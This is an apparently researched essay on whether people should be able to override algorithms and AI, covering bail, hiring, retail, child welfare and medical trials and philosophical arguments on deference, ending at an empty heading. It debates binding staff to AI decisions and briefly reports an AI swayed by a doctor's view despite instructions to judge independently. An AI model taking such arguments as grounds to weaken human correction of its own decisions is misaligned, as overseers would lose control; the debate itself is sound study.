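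Institutions could also follow the algorithm only in the kinds of cases that people predictably get wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by the economist Ashesh Rambachan on a different set of bail cases, in which at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Letting the algorithm make only the decisions where those errors occurred produced better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether letting it make every decision was an improvement depended on how one weighed jailing people against the risk of releasing them.

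### A randomized trial with the opposite result

A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, did better than a risk-scoring formula. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score based on nine facts about criminal history and age. The score was used to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature, and the judge saw the recommendation in only about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random.

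Randomization deals with part of the selective labels problem. Nobody knows how many defendants in each half would have misbehaved if released on a signature, but the number should be about the same in both because chance divided them. This unknown number cancels out when the researchers subtract one half's error rate from the other's, so they can tell whether seeing the score changed the judge's error rate without knowing the rate itself. They could calculate only a range for the score acting alone, because the outcome is missing for defendants who were given cash bail by the judge but would have been released on a signature under the score.

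Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 6 percentage points more often but didn't reduce errors. The judge still overruled it in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient. Following the recommendation in every case would have led to significantly more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but the paper is from 2024, and any model available then is far behind current ones.

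The two bail studies conflict less than they seem to. The Dane County score recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25% when deciding without the score. Most defendants don't misbehave, so a stricter rule will usually make more mistakes even if it ranks defendants well by risk. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing the judge and algorithm at the same release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as issued.

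A court considering a binding commitment needs both kinds of evidence. A formula can identify risky defendants better than the court's judges and still do harm if its cut-off is badly set. Dane County could have moved the cut-off before making the formula binding, but a court that committed first would have set bail unnecessarily for many people.

### Hiring against the test

Employers also can't see how the applicants they reject would have performed, and they don't have random assignment to help. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for one kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-center work. An online questionnaire rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

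The data covered nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after testing began. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, which makes sense in a business where the median worker lasted 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. Because locations adopted the test at different times, Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it, and those hired with it stayed substantially longer. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red, even though managers had presumably picked the most promising yellow and red applicants.

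To assess overrides, they compared managers with each other instead of guessing how rejected applicants would have done. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. If managers made exceptions only when they had useful information the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers, but their hires left sooner. The managers didn't seem to be trading longer stays for faster work either, because in the firms that recorded output per hour, more exceptions didn't go with higher output.

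The study has no record of job offers. If a green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire appears in the data as an exception, though the manager never chose to make one. A location that struggles to attract good applicants might therefore show many exceptions and poor retention without any bad judgment by its manager. Hoffman and colleagues controlled for the quality of the applicant pool, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. Their results also compare managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so a manager who makes one exception a year, for an applicant she knows well, may still be right to do so.

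### Retailers that tested their own staff

A retailer, unlike a court, can block some overrides at random and measure the effect on profit. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, describe such an experiment at a seller of replacement car parts. The merchants who managed its products overrode its decision software 71% of the time, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. These overrides cut profitability by 5.77%.

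The loss came from mature and declining products. For products whose sales were still growing, the merchants' overrides raised profitability, probably because the software had little sales history for newer products and the merchants' knowledge counted for more. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests a way to use that knowledge without overrides. The merchants could choose which products to stock, and the algorithm could then decide how much inventory goes to each store.

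The online fashion retailer Zalando tried to predict which overrides would be bad. Its pricing algorithm sets discounts by country, but category managers can cut a price further. The managers know about fashion trends that the data don't capture, but they apply the same discount in every country. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, reported in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. In the first, they took the half of proposed overrides that the company's forecasts ranked lowest and blocked a random selection of them for 15 days. Sales of the affected products fell by 65%, but profit rose by 237%, from a small base.

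The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. This time, blocking had no significant effect on overall profit. But it reduced profit among the overrides that the forecasts ranked in the top half, so those overrides had been raising profit. Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount that may be meant to clear stock before the season ends, and a longer trial might have found more benefit from the managers' overrides.

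The category managers in the first experiment didn't know it was taking place, so they kept proposing prices as usual. That makes the comparison clean, but an announced ban on overrides might have different effects. Managers who knew that nobody would use their prices might stop following the market closely, as the employee in Athey and colleagues' model would.

Staff in other businesses overrule software for both good and bad reasons. At the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, software recommended a box for each order but didn't account for items that fold or squash, and workers could see that a smaller box would do. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet write in their survey of such cases that workers also sometimes chose a larger box than recommended, perhaps because it was less effort to pack, even if it took longer and cost more.

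### When the score itself is wrong

All of these studies looked at algorithms that were working as designed. An error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what people do when an algorithm malfunctions. The county's child-welfare hotline uses a risk score from 1 to 20 to help staff decide which calls to investigate. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is high enough, the software marks the call as a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

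For some time after the tool's launch in August 2016, a fault in the database queries gave it zeros instead of real information about some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw for 11,802 calls with the scores they should have seen. The corrected scores gave a benchmark for every call, including those that nobody investigated, so the missing outcomes were less of a problem.

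Workers sent for investigation 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, against about 30% of the rest. After visiting, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underscored families, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low, workers were about as likely to investigate a truly high-risk call as one the software had marked correctly.

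De-Arteaga and colleagues believe the workers managed this because they could still look up the family's original records and had heard the call themselves. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and new staff who have always had one might not do as well. The workers seem to have corrected for the fault one call at a time without realizing it was there, so their overrides didn't amount to a warning about the system.

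The study measures workers against the score the tool should have produced, and a worker who disagrees with that score may be right or wrong, so it doesn't show that workers would beat a working score. Workers also followed more than half of the mistaken mandatory flags, though some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons unrelated to the score. People may also catch errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too low for violent offenses.

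Who is harmed by overrides also varies. In Allegheny County, there was no sign that workers' willingness to follow the score differed by race in a way that harmed Black families. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention.

The right to override partly protects against a broken algorithm, but overrides can do harm while the algorithm works. Suppose they add 2.4 points of misconduct in normal times, as in the mid-Atlantic city, and would prevent 10 points while the algorithm is broken. Unrestricted override is then the better policy only if the algorithm is broken more than about 19% of the time. If overrides would prevent 50 points instead, the threshold drops to about 5%. The right to override is less useful if the institution can find faults some other way. In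 Allegheny County, recalculating a sample of scores from the stored records would have revealed the missing data without any overrides.

### Simple scores and current AI

Most of these tools were scoring systems much simpler than current AI. The mid-Atlantic city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age and past arrests, and the hiring test converted questionnaire answers into one of three colors. Zalando's system, which forecasts weekly demand for each product in each country, is the most sophisticated of the group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools used in criminal justice rely on old statistical methods. They could identify only one that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

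A better algorithm should make the average override look worse. Angelova and colleagues tested this by replacing the city's points score with a machine-learning model that used the same facts. Misconduct fell by a further 0.4 points on average, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. The gain was small, probably because a few facts about age and criminal record have limited predictive value, however a model combines them.

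The best judges seem to have beaten the points score by making good use of details it ignored. Some of those details, such as signs of mental illness, were in the written report, which a language model could also read. If the model weighed them as well as the best judges did, a court would have less reason to exempt those judges from a commitment not to override it. But the model could also pick up the weaker judges' habits, such as treating a missing phone number as a danger sign, particularly if its developers trained it to imitate past decisions.

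A more sophisticated model wouldn't have prevented the fault in Allegheny County, because any model that receives zeros in place of a family's history will misjudge that family. Workers there noticed that something was wrong because they had information about the case that didn't come from the model. If an AI reads the file and staff see only its summary, they lose that independent information, and the right to overrule the AI becomes much less useful.

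## Does human review help when the AI performs better than the reviewer?

A hospital deciding whether to let its doctors overrule a language model needs to know how the doctors and the model perform together, compared with the model alone. Many experiments have tested a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023.

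Overall, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

One group of researchers used the same experimental design for two tasks and found that giving people the final say made decisions less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on the other. Participants saw an AI's prediction and then gave their own answer. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. At identifying birds in photos, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task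 are also better at telling when to trust the AI. On the hotel reviews, people with the AI were 14 points more accurate than people alone but four points less accurate than the AI alone. The comparison with the AI alone is the one that should matter to an institution considering a binding commitment.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 if outlying experiments are left out. Combinations did better where people and the AI handled different parts of a task,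 though the team treats this finding as exploratory.

Both analyses compare the human-AI combination with whichever of the two scored higher alone in each experiment. This makes the combination look slightly worse than it should, because some of the higher scores were partly luck. A hospital has to choose between doctors and AI before the scores are known.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. On average, the teams did no better than the AI alone. This is a reason to doubt that reviewers improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that they reduce it.

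### Assistance, review and override

Most of these studies tested AI assistance, in which the AI gives advice and a person makes the decision, although they are often cited as evidence about human oversight. In human review, the AI proposes a decision and a person checks it before it takes effect. A right of override allows a person to change the AI's decision but doesn't require anyone to check it.

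In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI assisted a person, who made the final decision after receiving its input. A doctor with only a right of override could instead leave most of the AI's decisions alone and step in when something looked badly wrong. She might make fewer bad changes than the people in these experiments, who had to answer every case, but she might also stop paying attention and catch fewer errors.

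None of the medical trials below tested the right itself by blocking overrides at random, as the car-parts seller and Zalando did.

### Trials with doctors

In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the doctors, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

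A 2026 trial used the same cases but changed how doctors and the AI worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors a customized GPT-4 that presented its analysis beside the doctor's, listed their disagreements and commented on each diagnosis. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources such as medical references and web searches. They averaged 85% if they saw the AI's analysis before answering, and 82% if they answered first and could revise after seeing it. The AI alone averaged 87%.

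Assisted doctors finished well behind the AI in 2024, but in this trial one group came within two points of it, and the AI's lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The AI's average comes from only 30 answers, however, so the trial could easily have missed a real gap of a few points. This result weakens the claim that involving doctors must make a strong AI's results worse. But the doctors didn't improve on the AI either, so the trial gives hospitals no evidence that involving them helps.

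Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement over 2024. But the doctors also differed between the trials: 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gave general physicians GPT-5.4, the most recent model in any of these trials. The 101 participants wrote management plans for real cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions in these cases by how much they would help or harm the patient. Physicians with AI scored higher than those without it, but lower than many AI systems alone.

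The physicians lost points mostly by leaving out good recommendations the AI had made. Adding those recommendations to their plans would have produced better scores than either the physicians or the AI achieved. The physicians therefore knew some useful things the AI missed, but they lost more by dropping its advice than they gained by adding their own. A physician who could add to the AI's plan but not delete from it might have done better than both, as long as her additions were sound.

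In at least one other study, physicians' input improved the diagnoses that AI models gave for complex cases. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* summarizes the research, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025.

All of these trials used written cases, which probably put the doctors at a disadvantage. Someone else had already examined the patient and decided what to write down, so the doctor knew nothing about the patient that the AI didn't. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught faulty scores partly because they had heard the call themselves, and a doctor at the bedside has similar firsthand information.

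### When the AI is wrong

Other researchers have planted errors in an AI's advice to see whether doctors notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and named the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

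The doctors were an unreliable safeguard, even after training, but the same figures are evidence against binding them to the AI. If these doctors did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, they reached the right diagnosis in roughly 60% of the altered ones. Doctors who had to follow the AI would have got all three altered cases wrong, assuming each planted error changed the AI's leading diagnosis.

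*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than any institution should accept from an AI it had promised to follow. Experiments with planted errors can measure what share of mistakes reviewers catch, but the value of review also depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong in 30 cases out of 1,000 and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, which is 18. If rejecting a right answer is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, the reviewers do more harm than good once they reject more than 18 of the 970 right answers, or about 2%.

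Doctors can easily exceed that rate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer multiple-choice dermatology questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

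The paper's figures also make it possible to compare the assisted physicians with the AI. Out of 736 decisions, there were 171 in which the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and 48 in which it was the other way round. The AI was therefore right 644 times, or 87.5%, and the final answers divide up as follows:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
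| AI right | 577 | 67 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 61 |

The physicians would have done about five points better by copying the AI every time. When the AI was right, they failed to adopt its answer about 10% of the time. In the 98 cases where only one of the two was right in the end, the physician was right in 31, or 32%. By the break-even rule, letting physicians depart from the AI is better only if following a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could well be true when following a wrong answer means missing a melanoma and rejecting a right one means doing an unnecessary biopsy.

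These numbers come from exam questions, some of which may have been in the AI's training data. The AI was Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model well behind current ones. A better model would make fewer errors for physicians to catch, but physicians might also reject its correct answers less often.

Showing the AI's sources didn't reliably help physicians tell good advice from bad. When the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The difference is large, though it comes from only 48 cases. If a hospital relies on cited sources to help its doctors catch errors, those sources may make the most convincing errors harder to catch.

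A reviewer also adds little if she and the AI fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats this overlap as what decides whether a second reader makes care safer. The overlap can grow when one of them sees the other's answer first. In a sample of cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it answered first. The doctor's view apparently swayed the AI, even though it had been instructed to analyze the case independently.

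Combining people and AI can work well when their errors differ. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several people and several AIs diagnosed written cases most accurately, because people and AIs made systematically different mistakes. A doctor could contribute a diagnosis to such a group without the power to overrule its conclusion.

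### The case for AI without doctors

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills by relying on it. They write that once AI is consistently better, keeping humans in the loop to correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance."

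Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In another study, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

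Two of the four authors could profit if people accept their argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check how well the evidence supports the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

Wu and colleagues and Chanda and colleagues provide fairly good evidence that AI alone does better than assisted doctors on written cases, although Everett and colleagues found no clear gap. The evidence does not establish that correcting the AI's errors makes care worse. That claim relies on the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people almost always made the decisions themselves. A doctor who intervenes in one case in a hundred might still do more good than harm.

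Robert Wachter, a physician whose book on medical AI the essay criticizes, accepts part of its argument. In Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote him as agreeing that, given well-prepared facts, AI will often outperform doctors, who "may sometimes get in the way". But he thinks the essay neglects what doctors offer beyond diagnosis and treatment choices. He also points to an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when laypeople described the case.

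Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in that study were passing on someone else's symptoms, and that one of them described "the worst headache" of a patient's life as a bad headache. They also cite a study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient by online chat and recommended treatment, and a physician then saw the patient and made a separate recommendation. The AI's recommendations were better, even though the physicians had access to them.

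This is the best evidence against the idea that doctors do better once they meet the patient. However, the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, and higher-rated recommendations do not necessarily lead to healthier patients.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji makes a similar point about the essay as a whole. He recalls that medicine has a long history of improving measures that turned out to have little effect on patients. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failure. That trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so Emanuel could answer that the clinicians didn't make good use of its advice. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, supports Ranji's broader complaint. It found that most of the studies measured short-term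 performance on a task rather than patient outcomes.

The American Medical Association rejects the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practicing medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he also objected that some of the cited studies were only simulations and that some contradict the essay's conclusions (*《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对*, 2026). His objection to the evidence is stronger than his argument about what practicing medicine involves, which doesn't explain why a doctor should be able to overrule a diagnosis that is more likely to be right than her own.

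Two other physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because AI cannot accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome (reported in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). If so, a hospital might keep the right to override AI even when overrides make care slightly worse on average.

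### The comparison with chess

Chess is a popular example of people becoming a burden to a machine. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to Medical Economics, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 AI alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and AI.

This history fits the essay's prediction about where medicine is heading, but not its rule that AI alone is best once it consistently beats people. If teams fell behind only around 2017, human partners were still useful for years after computers overtook the best players. A hospital might therefore act too early if it took away its doctors' right to override the AI as soon as the AI outscored them.

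Chess also lacks most of the conditions that make overrides valuable elsewhere. The player and the computer see the same board, so the player has no private information. The computer always has the true position, whereas Allegheny County's software sometimes worked from incomplete data. And everyone agrees on what counts as winning in chess, but in medicine a patient may care more about avoiding side effects than about living longer.

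Chess players could find out when human partners stopped helping computers, because human-computer teams and computers alone could play each other as often as needed and every game had a clear result. Hospitals have no comparable record. As Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge, rules on liability, regulation and payment limit how often an AI can treat real patients alone.

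## Should people obey a more reliable AI or only take its advice into account?

Suppose a hospital did have a good record of its software treating patients alone, and the record showed that the software diagnoses better than the doctors. A doctor who disagrees with the software could treat its diagnosis as strong evidence to weigh against her own reasons, or she could set her own reasons aside and do what it recommends. Philosophers argued about this choice long before AI, mostly about governments, judges and human experts. The best-known argument for setting one's own reasons aside comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz.

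### Raz's account of authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz defends what he calls the service conception, on which authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. Its main test, the normal justification thesis, is whether people would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by following their own judgment. For example, a nurse already has good reason to give a child a safe dose. The hospital's dosing table passes this test if she gives safe doses more often by using it than by working out each dose herself.

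Raz's pre-emption thesis holds that an authority's directive should replace a person's own reasons on the matter rather than be weighed alongside them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he imagines two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator has already considered both sides, so a party who weighs the ruling against her own side of the case counts the same reasons twice. A doctor using AI software may be in a different position. If a patient told her something that was never recorded in the file, the software's recommendation doesn't reflect it, so she can weigh it without counting anything twice.

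Raz's independence condition also limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Software might predict better than a woman herself which of two suitors would make her happier, but it doesn't follow that she should marry the one it picks. Raz also excludes any part of a domain where people know the supposed authority does worse. An AI that reads chest scans better than radiologists overall would have no authority over children's scans if it was known for misreading them.

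Raz leaves open whether people may disregard a directive that is clearly wrong, but he notes that this exception could be compatible with pre-emption, because a clear mistake isn't the same as a large one. If someone adds up a column containing exactly one fraction and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. Another total might be off by thousands, and nobody would know without redoing the sum. An AI that prescribes penicillin to a patient whose file lists a penicillin allergy has made a clear mistake. A doctor can catch it without redoing the diagnosis, so she can override it without bringing back the errors that the hospital adopted the AI to avoid.

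Raz had people and institutions in mind. A diagnostic model doesn't command anyone, so if a hospital tells its doctors to follow one, the hospital's rule has to pass these tests.

### Why weighing can do worse than following

Giving even a little weight to one's own view can produce more errors than always following a more reliable AI. Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer the same 400 yes-or-no questions, where the two possible errors are equally harmful. The AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 288 cases and both wrong in 8. They disagree in the other 104, of which the AI gets 72 right and the doctor 32. If the doctor always follows the AI, she gets 360 right answers. If she sides with herself in half of the disagreements, with no particular skill at choosing which, she gets 340.

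If a doctor has only her own success rate and a more reliable AI's to go on, the AI is more likely to be right whenever they disagree. Giving her own view less weight doesn't help, because weighing the evidence correctly means following the AI every time, and her view can change the outcome only if she gives it too much weight.

Weighing the AI's advice can work better than obeying it when a doctor is more reliable than the AI on some cases and can tell which. Suppose she is right about 95% of the 100 patients she knows well and 75% of another 300, or 80% overall, while the AI is right about 90% of each group. If she decides the 100 herself and follows the AI on the rest, she gets 365 right on average, five more than if she always followed the AI. But each time she mistakes one of the 300 for a case she is good at and decides it herself, her chance of being right falls from 90% to 75%. After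 34 such mistakes, she would have done better to follow the AI on everything.

### Lange's middle position

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange applies the debate to AI. He describes a view he calls "AI Preemptionism": when a user rightly recognizes an AI as far better placed than she is to find the truth in some domain, its output should replace her own reasons for or against a belief. He sees the view's appeal, which rests on the same reasoning about track records as the example above, but rejects it on three grounds.

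One risk is that users defer uncritically. Any authority can overlook something a layperson knows, but an AI's strong record may lead users to assume it has already considered their reasons. Another is that errors become entrenched. People who have learned to trust a bad authority find it hard to stop, and Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it doesn't hesitate or show doubt as a struggling human expert might. The last is that people lose reasons they understand, as when a doctor drops her own in favor of an AI's unexplained verdict.

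Language models can now write out their reasoning, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that this may make users more willing to defer to them because they seem more rational than a person. Users may also infer from an AI's success at a narrow task that it is competent at tasks nobody has tested it on.

Lange's alternative is that users should treat the AI's output as a weighty reason among their other reasons. In practice, they defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference if:

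- the question falls outside the domain in which tests have validated the AI
- there are signs that the AI is biased or keeps making errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly didn't consider

This is closer to pre-emption than Lange suggests, because the user defers outside these situations. An institution could write most of the list into a binding commitment. The competence boundary excludes questions outside the AI's domain, whoever can withdraw the system can handle recurring errors, and a second AI could flag disagreements. The exception for the user's own reasons is harder to write down, since only she can say whether she has noticed something the AI missed, and a doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis can nearly always point to something. If she is a poor judge of when her reasons matter, this exception in effect lets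 her override the AI whenever she disagrees.

Lange is also writing about belief, whereas a commitment restricts action. A doctor who must follow the software can still think it is wrong and record her own diagnosis in the notes. She keeps her own reasons for her view, but if she never acts on them, she may still lose her skills, as Lange fears. He thinks few current systems meet his conditions for deference, and that narrow medical-imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come closest.

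### Himmelreich's argument for binding

Himmelreich doubts that people can pick out the cases where they should trust themselves. His argument for taking humans out of the loop in some situations has five steps:

1. Human oversight of AI requires people who are good at overseeing AI.
2. People who receive AI advice mistake difficult cases for easy ones.
3. As a result, they follow the advice less at the moments when following it would help most.
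4. Decision makers who recognize this limitation in themselves should commit in advance to defer, as Odysseus (Ulysses) did.
5. If they fail to do so, third parties may make the commitment for them.

The argument's first step holds only for some kinds of oversight. A doctor deciding whether to overrule the AI has to judge how hard the case is, but a committee reviewing a year of error rates doesn't. The argument therefore applies to overriding the AI in individual cases, not to withdrawing the whole system. Even in individual cases, human oversight can be worth keeping when people are poor at it, if the few errors they catch are serious enough, as the break-even rule shows.

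There is good experimental evidence that people misjudge their own abilities. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), people could either classify each item themselves or hand it to an AI. They delegated badly because they couldn't tell what they were good at, even though they seemed to appreciate the AI's help and tried hard to follow a delegation strategy that the researchers gave them. The combination beat the AI alone when the AI chose which items to hand to people, but the researchers found no such improvement when people chose. The participants were like a doctor who can't pick out the 100 patients she knows well. An override is a slightly different choice, however, because a doctor who has seen the AI disagree with her has a warning that the case may be harder than it looked.

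It is less clear that people reject advice when they need it most. In *Guided By AI* (2024), people exploring data used 57% of the AI's suggestions when their task was hard and 50% when it was easy. This is the opposite of what Himmelreich's argument predicts, although the effect was small. Each group had either the hard task or the easy one, so nobody had to spot the hard cases in a mixed set. The AI was also less accurate on the hard task. Himmelreich's argument requires the AI to have its biggest advantage where people are wrongly confident, and an institution can't assume that it does.

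People can also trust AI too much on hard questions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. The questions were chosen to be difficult and to be ones on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, participants almost stopped admitting that they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. This supports the view that people are bad at overseeing AI, but binding them to the AI's advice wouldn't prevent this kind of error.

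Himmelreich's advice to bind oneself also seems hard to follow, because people who can't tell when they are wrong may not realize that they can't. AI may make this problem worse. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews evidence that using language models can improve people's work while making them worse at judging its accuracy. But a doctor can still learn from the clinic's records what she fails to notice in individual cases.

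### Would training or better displays do instead?

If people override badly because they misjudge their own ability, correcting the misjudgment might be enough. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) showed some participants an explanation of how an AI generally makes its predictions. These participants became better at judging how well they could do the task themselves, and then delegated to the AI more often and more effectively. They benefited mainly when the explanation showed that the AI reasoned differently from them, which made them less overconfident.

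Displays can also reduce excessive trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes with an AI that was wrong on six of 30 questions. Highlighting the AI's path made people less likely to accept its wrong answers, but only when the mazes were hard. A highlighted path is easy to check, but a diagnosis usually isn't. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, cited sources seemed to make wrong answers more convincing.

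Training has worked less well. The doctors in Pakistan missed many planted errors despite their course, and participants in Fügener and colleagues' study still did poorly when given a delegation strategy. Financial incentives help somewhat. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones, people followed the bad advice less, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI.

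None of these remedies would work on someone who overrides the AI for other reasons. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested what happens when people worry about how they look to others. People with this worry followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. They already knew that the recommendations were 85% accurate, so a better display wouldn't have told them anything they needed to know. A rule against overrides would have stopped them, and following the AI would no longer have made them look unable to manage alone.

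A hospital can find out which problem it has by testing its doctors with the improved display on past cases with known outcomes. If their overrides pass the break-even rate, Himmelreich's argument no longer applies to them. Others accept that oversight often fails but want to redesign it. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* warns that oversight can become an "illusion of control" but considers it necessary, and proposes moving away from having people approve outputs after the fact. An institution could do that and still bind its staff in individual cases, provided it gave them some other way to keep the system in check.

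### May someone else do the binding?

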